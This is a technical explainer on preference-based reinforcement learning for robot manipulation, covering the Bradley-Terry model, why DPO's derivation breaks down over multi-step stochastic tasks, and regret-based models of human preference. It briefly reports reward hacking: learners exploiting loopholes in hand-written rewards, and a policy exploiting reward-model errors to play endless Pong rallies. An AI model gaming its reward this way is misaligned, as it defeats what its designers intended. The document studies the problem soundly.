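# Learning from pairwise preferences in multi-step control and robotic manipulation

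## What does it mean for a robot to learn from pairwise preferences?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine from judgements that one behaviour is better than another. It requires neither a hand-written formula for good behaviour nor demonstrations for the machine to copy. The term overlaps with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is better known from language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses RLHF for the wider field, including corrections, advice and numerical ratings, and keeps the older name, preference-based reinforcement learning, for relative judgements such as comparisons and rankings. The main application in robotics is manipulation, in which an arm handles objects.

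Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. A person watches two clips, each a second or two long. In clip A, the gripper comes down behind the handle and drags the drawer out a few centimetres. In clip B, it slides along the front of the drawer and stops beside the handle. The person picks A. The training program uses that answer, and perhaps several hundred more like it, to produce a rule for moving the arm.

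Drawer opening is one of the 50 tasks in *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a simulated suite built around a single robot arm at a table. Other tasks include pressing buttons, closing doors and putting a peg in a hole. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), an updated release of the suite, classes drawer opening among the tasks that combine grasping an object with applying force to it. Much of the research on preferences in manipulation uses these tasks, so the definitions will also use the drawer as their example.

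### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t the world is in a *state* sₜ. Meta-World describes it with 39 numbers: the position of the gripper and how far open it is, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same readings from one step earlier, and the position of the goal. The *action* aₜ is four numbers between −1 and 1, three to move the gripper and one to drive its fingers. *Transition probabilities* P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier history does not help predict the next state. Camera images rarely satisfy this, since the gripper may hide the handle. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains robot arms from images, therefore treats the image as a partial view of the state.

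A *policy* π(a | s) is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy once from a starting position produces a *trajectory*, the complete record of that attempt, which lasts up to 500 steps in Yu and colleagues' experiments. A *segment* is a stretch of consecutive states and actions cut from a trajectory, like each of the two drawer clips.

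The *reward* r(s, a) is a number for how good it is to take action a in state s, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a *discount* γ:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Yu and colleagues use a discount factor of γ = 0.99 in their experiments, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 as much as an immediate one. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, but in the preference setting the robot isn't given the reward. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) assume that the person has a reward function in mind, but that the robot never observes it and has to infer it from answers to questions such as "Do you prefer trajectory A or B?"

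The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return from taking that action first and then following the policy, minus the state's value. Suppose the gripper is just above the handle and the value is 40. If lowering it first leads to an expected return of 43, lowering has an advantage of 3. If backing away leads to 35, backing away has an advantage of −5. Under an optimal policy, no action has a positive advantage, because the value already assumes the best choice.

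In a *contextual bandit*, the policy sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward, and the choice has no effect on which situation comes next. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that preference methods for language models treat each query this way, with one reward for the answer, even though real conversations go back and forth. This simplification fails when a robot opens a drawer. If the fingers close two centimetres short of the handle, later pulls won't move the drawer, however well the arm executes them. The policy also determines which states it will reach, so a small change in early behaviour can carry the arm into positions that no labelled clip contains.

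### From choices to scores

To learn from the person's pick, a program needs a formula that connects picks to numbers. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for rankings built from paired comparisons. Each clip gets a score S, and the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(S(A)) / (exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B))))

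When two clips have equal scores, the probability that one is preferred over the other is 0.5. If one clip scores higher by 1, its probability of being preferred is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, and if it scores higher by 3, the probability is 0.95. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can establish only the difference between scores, not their absolute level.

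The score itself is usually the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the segment. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, computed it from a neural network's estimate of the reward at each step and left out the discount, which amounts to assuming that the viewer does not care when in the clip the good part comes. (Whether people judge clips by summed reward at all, or by the quality of the decisions in them, is a matter of dispute.)

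Fitting the network means minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one labelled pair is

loss = −log P(the clip the person chose is preferred)

and for a dataset is the sum over all pairs. If the model gives clip A a probability of 0.73 and the person did choose A, the loss is 0.31. Had the person chosen B, it would be 1.31. The pressure on the score difference is proportional to one minus the probability of the observed choice, here 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so confident correct predictions hardly move the network and surprises move it a good deal.

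Christiano and colleagues let people prefer one of two clips, call them equally good, or call them impossible to compare. The loss treats a tie as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers dropped pairs that people couldn't compare. They also assumed that one answer in ten is a random guess. This caps the predicted probability of either preference at 0.95, however far apart the scores are, and keeps a single careless answer from pushing the scores to extremes.

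### Why compare clips at all?

A programmer could try to write the reward by hand, as Yu and colleagues did for drawer opening. Their formula gives up to 5 points per step for how close the handle is to its target position and up to 5 more for how close the gripper is to the handle, with horizontal error weighted three times as heavily as vertical error. It works in simulation, but it needs the handle's exact coordinates, which a robot in a kitchen generally doesn't have. It has no term for jerking the drawer or scraping its front. A gripper resting on the handle of a closed drawer also gets at least half the available points at every step. Yu and colleagues judge success separately, by whether the handle ends within 3 cm of its target, because the size of the reward doesn't directly show how well a policy does the job.

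Rewarding only success avoids encouraging half-finished attempts, but it gives the learner very little information, since an untrained arm almost never opens a drawer by accident. Intermediate rewards help with that, but they allow what Kaufmann and colleagues call reward hacking, in which the learner exploits loopholes in the formula and collects reward without the intended result. Rewards are even harder to write for everyday tasks, which can have many requirements. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several for setting a table: the arrangement of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and not pointing a knife at anyone nearby. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) tested hand-written preferences on grocery-checkout tasks. A planner with manually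 coded preferences averaged 0.57 on a ranking measure whose maximum is 1, against 0.89 for a score learned from user feedback. Rules such as "do not carry heavy items over fragile ones" were hard to specify.

The other obvious route is to demonstrate the task and train the policy to copy the recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning. This is awkward on an arm with many joints because, as Jain and colleagues explain, the demonstrator has to supply the arm's whole configuration at each moment, consistently in space and time, as well as the position of the hand. Liu and colleagues add that people often find it easier to rank behaviours than to demonstrate a good one, and that learners tend to overfit to the flaws in poor demonstrations. A policy trained to copy also has trouble outperforming the demonstrator.

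Hejna and colleagues observe that larger datasets inevitably include suboptimal behaviour. A set of recorded drawer attempts, for example, will contain fumbles and near misses as well as clean pulls. Plain behaviour cloning imitates all of them. A learner trained on comparisons can learn which parts of the data to favour, and the fumbles become useful because the worse clip in a pair is as informative as the better one.

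Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, such as marks out of ten. They also tested both kinds of target using labels computed from the true reward instead of human judgments. On continuous control tasks, where actions are real numbers such as joint forces, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from total rewards. They attributed this to the widely varying scale of the rewards.

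But a comparison loses information. If one clip is faster and the other safer, "which is better?" has no clear answer, and two short segments may come from different stages of the task. Torne and colleagues asked annotators to compare whole attempts separately on qualities that the annotators could name themselves, such as speed or carefulness. Across four real and two simulated tasks, their policies beat methods based on success labels alone or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points. This suggests that part of the difficulty in learning from preferences comes from the question annotators are asked, not from the learning algorithm.

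### Collecting labels before or during training

In *online* collection, training repeats a cycle. The current policy moves the arm and records new attempts, the program selects pairs of clips to be labeled, the labels update the reward estimate, and the policy trains on the new estimate. In *offline* learning, all the recordings and labels exist before training starts, and the arm makes no further attempts until training ends. Some methods, such as the one from Torne and colleagues, can either train once on a fixed dataset or repeat the cycle with new attempts and labels.

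When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training and let the policy keep practising, the results were poor. As the policy improved, it reached states unlike those in the early clips. The reward estimate was unreliable in these new states, and the policy learned to exploit the errors. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. This isn't evidence against offline learning in general, because a fully offline learner can't reach new states and practise against a faulty reward there. It has a related problem, though, because nothing corrects it if it prefers actions outside its data.

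Online collection can be unsafe and labor-intensive, because a real arm can break things as it explores and every round needs someone to answer questions. Liu and colleagues reduce the physical risk by training a model of how the world responds to actions and showing people imagined attempts instead of real ones. Wu and colleagues replace the person with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which compares two clips given a description of the task. They note that the process is circular at the start, because the arm learns from comparisons, but comparing two aimless motions from an untrained arm teaches it nothing about opening a drawer. They therefore have the same model write a rough reward as code, which gets the arm near the handle before the comparisons take over. The model also gives no preference when clips look too alike, so they predict which pairs it can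 tell apart and query those. Their system averaged 88.9% success on six Meta-World tasks, including drawer opening.

Many experiments replace the person or vision-language model with an *oracle labeller*, a program that answers by looking up the true reward or consulting an expert policy. Oracles are cheap and repeatable, but they are an idealisation, and Wu and colleagues object that they rely on the reward signal that preference learning is supposed to do without. In Christiano and colleagues' simulated robotics tasks, human labels were typically between 50% and 100% as efficient as oracle labels. Human labels did better than oracle labels on one task, a four-legged walker, apparently because the instructions told people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

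### From checkout counters to deep networks

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern field to two 2011 papers, by Akrour and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, which independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. Two years later, Jain and colleagues brought trajectory preferences to a manipulator, using a Baxter robot that moved groceries past a checkout. Users either went down a ranked list of planned paths and clicked the first one better than the robot's top-ranked path, or took hold of the arm and corrected a point on the path, rather than choosing between two clips. Each response marked one path as better than another, and the program shifted the weights of a linear scoring function towards the features of the better path. Five users trained the robot on ten tasks, averaging about five pieces of feedback and five and a half minutes per task.

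In this design, a conventional planner proposed complete paths, including the individual steps, and the learned score was used only to rank them. Formally, this is close to a contextual bandit, because the system makes a single choice of path for each scene and that choice gets a single score.

Christiano and colleagues trained two deep networks. One estimated the reward from human comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds, and the other served as the policy and trained on that estimate by reinforcement learning. With 700 human labels, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks, although each result with human labels comes from a single run. The method also trained a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.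 Reaching the same performance with single frames instead of clips would have taken significantly more comparisons.

This approach required a full round of reinforcement learning after the reward was estimated. Researchers later found ways to skip that step for language models. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO was derived for a single choice, but a robot makes hundreds of choices to open a drawer. Which part of the one-step formula fails when choices form a sequence? What change to the score or the training would fix it? And how can we tell which fix works when published results for the same fix often disagree?

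## Why does the one-step formula fail over many steps?

DPO needs no separate reward model because it writes the reward in terms of the policy. For a single choice, this leaves one unknown number per prompt, which cancels when a person compares two answers to the same prompt. Over many steps, the unknown number becomes the value of a state. Two clips of a robot arm usually start and end in different states, so these values don't cancel, and the loss that works for text fits the wrong quantity.

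### The derivation for one choice

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that earlier RLHF methods for language models already used. Given a prompt x, the policy π produces an answer y and earns a reward r(x, y). It also pays a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the policy from which training starts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

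E is an average over the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how strongly the difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near answers for which the reward estimate is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

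This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this expression into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

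Suppose there are two answers with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. Then Z is 1.86, and the optimal policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The log-ratios of these probabilities to the reference probabilities are 0.38 and −0.62. Adding log Z, which is 0.62, to each log-ratio recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

Computing Z for a language model would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels. In the example, 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, the true difference in reward. Writing σ for the logistic function, y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the other, the loss is

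loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The two networks already compute every probability in this formula. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. The derivation can therefore drop Z, which can't be inferred from comparisons and isn't needed for the policy. This works only when both answers respond to the same prompt. If people compared an answer to an easy prompt with an answer to a hard one, the difference between the two values of β log Z would remain in the score.

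### The derivation for a chain of actions

In an MDP, the objective adds up the discounted rewards and charges the penalty at every step. Let V(s) be the highest expected total from state s onward, with penalties included, and let Q(s, a) be the expected total after taking action a first, before the penalty for that action. They satisfy the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

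Here s′ is the next state and E averages over the transition probabilities. Choosing an action in state s is now a one-step problem with Q in place of the reward, so the earlier solution applies:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

V(s) has taken over the role of β log Z(x). Taking logarithms shows that β log(π*/π_ref) equals Q − V, the advantage of the action in this penalised problem. Some of these advantages are positive, unlike ordinary optimal advantages, because the penalty keeps the optimal policy from always choosing the best action. Replacing Q using the soft Bellman equation gives

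r(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The reward for one step therefore equals the log-ratio plus the value of the current state, minus the discounted average value of the next. To score a segment, add this up from its first state s₀ to its last state s_k. Without a discount, the result is

sum of rewards = β × (sum of log-ratios) + V(s₀) − V(s_k) + luck

The values of the states in between cancel, because each appears once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next. That leaves three terms that plain DPO omits:

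- The **start value**, V(s₀), is how promising the situation was when the segment began.
- The **end value**, V(s_k), is how promising it was when the segment stopped.
- The **luck** is the sum, over all steps, of the value of the state that actually followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed.

The start value cancels if both segments begin in the same state. The end value is zero if the task has ended, because no reward can follow. The luck is zero if transitions are deterministic, meaning each action in each state has only one possible result. When all three conditions hold, the segments' sums of log-ratios differ by exactly as much as their sums of rewards, and the DPO loss is correct for the whole sequence.

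Discounting changes the weights. If both the viewer's score and the value use γ, the end value is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.007 after 500, so the end value still matters in a short clip but counts for almost nothing in a long recording. If the viewer weighs every moment equally while the value is discounted, the values in between no longer cancel completely. 1% of each remains, which adds about 20 points for a 50-step clip through states worth 40 each.

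The missing terms can't be computed afterwards from the two policies. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the undiscounted equation for language-model agents and points out that the policies alone don't reveal V. It also proves that the log-ratio still equals the optimal advantage when transitions are random. The log-ratio therefore remains a meaningful measure of an action, but its sum is no longer the segment's reward.

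### Why text qualifies and robot clips usually don't

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) carries out this derivation for language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the new state is that text with the token added. The model's choice of token is random, but that randomness belongs to the policy, and each choice leads to only one possible next state. The two answers being compared also start from the same prompt and run until the model ends them, so all three conditions hold.

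The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the token-level derivation leads to the same loss as the one-step derivation. However, the token-level derivation interprets each token's log-ratio as the token's advantage, which is its reward plus the change in value it causes. To demonstrate this, Rafailov and colleagues inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. A model trained with DPO on comparisons of whole summaries gave the wrong tokens low scores and left most of the others almost unchanged. This result is encouraging, but it is qualitative and comes from a few examples.

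Text loses this property when the model interacts with something outside itself. Oh and colleagues explain that user replies and tool outputs enter the text without the model choosing them, and that the same action can lead to different replies.

Two drawer-opening clips of one or two seconds each usually fail to meet the first two conditions. One clip may begin with the gripper at the far side of the table and the other with the gripper already on the handle. Both typically end before the task is finished, perhaps with the drawer half open in one and still shut in the other.

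The amount of luck depends more on the setting. A simulator normally produces the same result from the same complete state and action, so luck may be close to zero. A physical arm adds luck because the fingers can slip or the drawer can stick. Incomplete observation has a similar effect, even in simulation. If a camera can't show whether the fingers have a firm hold, two situations that give the policy the same input can develop differently after the same command.

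Continuous actions cause a separate problem. A language model outputs a number for every possible token, so Rafailov and colleagues can interpret these outputs as Q-values. They say this interpretation does not generally hold in continuous spaces. A common robot policy outputs only the mean and spread of a bell curve over movements. The log-ratio of two such curves is always a quadratic function of the action, so it can't represent an advantage with separate peaks for grasping a handle from the left and from the right. The equation for r(s, a) still holds for the true optimal policy, but the network may not be able to represent that policy.

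### Two worked examples

Suppose the only reward comes when the drawer opens, β = 1, and there is no discounting or randomness. In the *approach* clip, the gripper moves towards the handle, and the value rises from 2 to 5. In the *waiting* clip, the gripper hovers beside the handle, and the value stays at 6. The drawer doesn't open in either clip, so both earn zero reward.

Comparing summed rewards gives the approach clip a 0.50 chance of being preferred. Under the optimal policy, however, each clip's log-ratios add up to its total reward plus its end value minus its start value. That gives 0 + 5 − 2 = 3 for the approach clip and 0 + 6 − 6 = 0 for the waiting clip, so the predicted chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or 0.95.

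If people really do judge by summed reward, they will split evenly on this pair. The optimal policy then has an average loss of 1.55, while a policy with equal log-ratio sums for the two clips has a loss of 0.69. Training would therefore push an already optimal policy away from the optimum by making it less likely to approach the handle. More labels wouldn't help, because the even split is correct and the error is in the formula. (If people instead judge the quality of the decisions, as the regret model assumes, the log-ratio sum is the right score.)

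The second example isolates the effect of luck. An arm pushes a stiff button, which goes down half the time. The arm then withdraws and the attempt ends, with a reward of 3 if the button is down and 0 if it isn't. Two attempts start in the same state and use the same push, but only one succeeds. The trained and reference policies both always withdraw after pushing.

The summed rewards are 3 and 0, so the successful attempt has a 0.95 chance of being preferred. The actions have the same log-ratios in both attempts, so DPO predicts 0.50. The difference in reward is entirely due to luck in which state followed the push. The average value after the push is 1.5, but the state that followed was worth 3 in the successful attempt and 0 in the other, so the luck is +1.5 and −1.5 respectively.

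The policy learns nothing about the push from the label, because raising the push's probability for the preferred attempt and lowering it for the rejected one cancel exactly. If the policy has other options after the push, training can reduce the loss only by changing what the policy does next. The policy becomes more likely to withdraw when the button is down and less likely to withdraw when it is stuck, even if withdrawing was equally sensible both times. On a real arm, two pushes are never quite identical, so training may also reinforce tiny differences in movement that had nothing to do with the success.

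Collecting many pairs doesn't fully average the luck away. Suppose one sequence of actions is truly better by 1, and luck either adds 3 to that difference or subtracts 3, with equal chance. People then prefer the better sequence 55% of the time, instead of the 73% they would without luck. A model without a luck term would therefore estimate the difference as only 0.2.

A separate reward model avoids these errors if people judge by summed reward. It can assign 3 points to the state in which the button is down, and it compares clips by their rewards without using state values. Reinforcement learning then tries the push repeatedly and averages over the outcomes. DPO shortens training by skipping reinforcement learning, but that stage is what accounts for later states and chance.

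### Why not reweight whole trajectories?

It may seem possible to avoid the value terms by treating a complete trajectory τ as a single answer and its start state as the prompt. With R(τ) for the trajectory's return, the one-step solution becomes

P*(τ) ∝ P_ref(τ) exp(R(τ)/β)

That is, take the trajectories that the reference policy produces and make those with high returns exponentially more likely. The trouble is that the probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor:

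P_ref(τ) = product over steps of π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The robot controls the action probabilities but not the transition probabilities, and reweighting by return changes both. In the button example, a successful attempt gets a weight of exp(3), about 20, and a failed attempt gets a weight of 1. Under the new distribution, the same push succeeds 95% of the time. No policy can achieve this, because the button still goes down only half the time.

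Keeping the actions from the reweighted trajectories and discarding the altered physics doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the arm can choose between that push, with an average reward of 1.5, and a reliable alternative worth 2. The reference policy chooses each half the time. With β = 1, the correct penalised policy chooses the risky push 38% of the time. But the risky push appears in 59% of the reweighted trajectories, because the reweighting favours those where it pays 3. A policy that copied those frequencies would choose the risky push too often, as if it could control whether the push succeeded.

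When transitions are deterministic, the start state and the actions determine the whole trajectory. Reweighting trajectories is then the same as reweighting action sequences, which a policy can do.

### The restriction in the theoretical literature

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward, provided that the compared sequences start in the same state and end in a terminal one. They define text generation as having deterministic transitions. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, extend the result beyond text to any task with a random start state and deterministic transitions, even if the learner doesn't know those transitions. Their proof relies on the sum of log-ratios matching the return, up to the value of the start state, on every trajectory. This match fails when transitions are random, and they believe DPO is then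 unsuitable without further changes.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) handles the end value differently, using trajectories that never end so that discounting shrinks it to nothing. The paper also replaces the policy's action probabilities with *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. The algebra still needs a shared start state and deterministic transitions, and the paper leaves more general cases open. This version is also harder to apply because it needs the reference policy's occupancy measure, which is generally difficult to compute.

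Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, state the same restriction and test DPO outside it. An agent starts in the centre of a 5 × 5 grid and makes 20 moves, collecting positive or negative rewards, but each move goes in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. Every attempt has the same start and the same length, so luck is the main violation of the conditions. Simulated evaluators compare the attempts using the Bradley-Terry model. These were the average returns of the final policies, each with a reported margin of 0.09:

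| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | −4.13 |
| Online DPO, with new comparisons during training | 1.71 |
| Reward model followed by reinforcement learning | 1.80 |
| Zhang and Ying's method, which compares slightly altered policies | 1.94 |

The derivation is stronger evidence for the restriction than the −4.13, because online DPO uses the same loss in the same random world and gets a result close to that of the reward model. Zhang and Ying attribute the poor result both to the loss, which assumes deterministic transitions, and to the penalty, which keeps the policy close to a weak reference policy. The recovery with online data suggests that the reference policy and the fixed dataset cause much of the gap. These experiments also keep the chance of reversal at 0.4, so they don't show how quickly DPO deteriorates as randomness increases.

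### When plain trajectory-level DPO suits a robot

Plain DPO still works well when people compare complete attempts from the same starting position and chance has little effect. For example, an operator might return the arm and drawer to the same place before each trial, record until the drawer is open or time runs out, and ask which attempt was better. If the hardware is repeatable, the start values cancel, the end values are zero and the luck is small. The time limit must end the task itself, not just the recording, and the policy must receive the remaining time as an input. Otherwise, an attempt that stops with the gripper on the handle still has a nonzero end value.

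Shorter clips can also qualify if they share both their first and last states, because the end values then cancel too. For example, they could show two routes from the same resting position to the same grasp. Clips cut at random from different attempts would not qualify. With a discount, the clips must also have the same length.

Some evidence from outside robotics suggests that the trajectory-level loss works when the environment is predictable. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained language models that solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. They compared complete solutions to the same problem and left the interpreter's output out of the loss, because the model hadn't generated those tokens. One seven-billion-parameter model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on school-level word problems and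 from 46.1% to 51.2% on a harder set. An interpreter normally returns the same output for the same program, so this setting is much closer to deterministic than a gripper touching a loose handle. The training also used repeated rounds of new data, so the gains don't show what a fixed set of comparisons would achieve.

Even when the three conditions are met, good results also require a reference policy that produces useful behaviour some of the time. Xie and colleagues construct a two-action problem in which the reference policy rarely tries the better action. Even online DPO can then remain well short of the optimum for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with 1/β. At β = 0.01, their bound is about 134,000 rounds. A robot therefore needs to start from a policy that already opens the drawer occasionally, such as one trained by behaviour cloning.

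A reward model may also need fewer comparisons than DPO, even in a deterministic task. For linear rewards and a correspondingly simple class of policies, Nika and colleagues find that the error from learning a reward scales with √(d/n), where d is the number of reward parameters and n is the number of comparisons. With the best choice of β, DPO's error scales the same way, but d is the number of policy parameters. A reward for "open the drawer without hitting it" may need only a few parameters, while a policy that does it needs many more. These bounds don't cover deep networks, but they suggest that a reward model is worth trying when labels are scarce and the goal is much simpler than the behaviour.

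## Do people compare the reward earned or the quality of the decisions?

Most work on learning from preferences assumes that people favour the clip with the higher total reward. If so, they would split evenly between the approach and waiting clips of the drawer task, but most people would probably pick the arm that is making progress. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people judge a clip by how good its decisions were, and that a learning program should score clips the same way.

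### Two ways to score a clip

The *partial return model* uses summed reward as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B)

The *regret model* keeps the logistic function, σ, but changes the score:

regret = sum over steps of [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

V* and Q* are like V and Q in the multi-step derivation of DPO, but without the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Each term in the regret is the negative of the optimal advantage, so an optimal action adds nothing, and a worse action adds the expected return lost by taking it. With discounting, both models multiply the term for step t by γᵗ.

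If transitions are deterministic, the values in the middle of the clip cancel:

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

Regret then includes the partial return, but it also takes account of the start and end values.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In each of two clips, the agent takes two steps without reaching the goal, but it moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. The steps towards the goal are optimal and have no regret. Each step away loses a point and adds a step to the remaining path, which loses another point, so the two steps have a total regret of 4. The regret model therefore predicts a 0.98 probability that a person prefers the clip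 that moves towards the goal.

Without the penalty per step, if the only reward came at the goal and there were no time limit or discount, arriving late would earn as much as arriving early. Moving away from the goal would then have zero regret, just like moving toward it. In a robot task that rewards only success, the regret model therefore needs a discount or a time penalty to distinguish progress from delay.

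Their other example is a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one clip, the car starts in a safe position and the clip ends just before a crash. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a scrape and 50 for a crash. The first clip contains no penalty, so the partial return model gives a 0.73 chance that people prefer it. But the first car has gone from safety to an almost certain loss of 50, while the second did the best it still could. The clips' regrets are 50 and 0, so the regret model gives a much higher chance that people prefer the second clip.

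The two models agree when the trajectories share a start state, end in terminal states and have deterministic transitions, which are also the conditions that make plain DPO correct. The choice of model therefore makes little difference when people compare two complete answers to one prompt. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete attempts rather than short clips for a related reason. It generates artificial labels from summed reward, which matches human judgements poorly on short clips. However, a label on a complete attempt gives less information about which steps were good.

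### What unlimited labels could reveal

Suppose people compared every possible pair of clips of a given length infinitely often, and their choices followed one of these models exactly. The model is *identifiable* if the labels always contain enough information to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. Only clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, the lowest possible. The labels rank all the clips, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal in each state, and this is enough to determine the optimal policies.

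The partial return model can fail this test when people label without error. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins a prize half the time and otherwise loses 10. The gamble is the better choice if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. A person who always picks the higher reward ranks a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss in both cases, so the labels are the same for both prizes. Occasional errors help in principle, because people make fewer of them when the difference in reward is larger. But under the model's formula, people here would choose the safe result over a win only about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9 and once in 60,000 if it is 11. Labels based on regret would show whether gambling is better than playing safe, however the gamble turned out.

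A more practical problem arises when attempts can end early. Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the constant can't be inferred from the labels. This is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, but if reaching the goal ends the attempt, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step gives the agent a reason never to finish. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments and suggest it may partly explain why researchers such as Christiano and colleagues give every task a fixed length.

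Partial return also fails for clips of a single step. These clips contain no later reward to discount, so their labels can't be used to infer the discount factor γ, even though γ can determine whether a small reward now is better than a large one later. This matters less if an engineer sets γ anyway.

Identifiability concerns which labels would be most useful, not which labels people give. It also assumes unlimited data, so Knox and colleagues tested smaller datasets in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. A program labeled the data for each model according to that model's own assumptions. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with and without errors in the labels.

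### What people chose in a delivery game

To see how people choose, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van drives around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point, and a roadblock subtracts 1 more. The researchers described the points as dollars and let people drive the van, then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, typically three moves long.

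They recruited 143 people online. They removed 58 for low scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 labels.

The researchers gave both models the true rewards and fitted only their scale. On held-out labels, the regret model's average cross-entropy loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore typically gave a probability of about 0.57 to the choice the person made, and the partial return model about 0.54. Neither model predicts individual choices well, and the researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree.

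Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is the more convincing evidence, because it shows that people were responding to something partial return doesn't measure.

Knox and colleagues also learned a reward function under each model and computed the best policy for it. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often than partial return. Partial return did this well only after the researchers added 375 labels to the 1,437 they had collected first, using pairs chosen to help it learn whether ending the game early was good or bad. Without the added labels, it led to policies worse than random driving.

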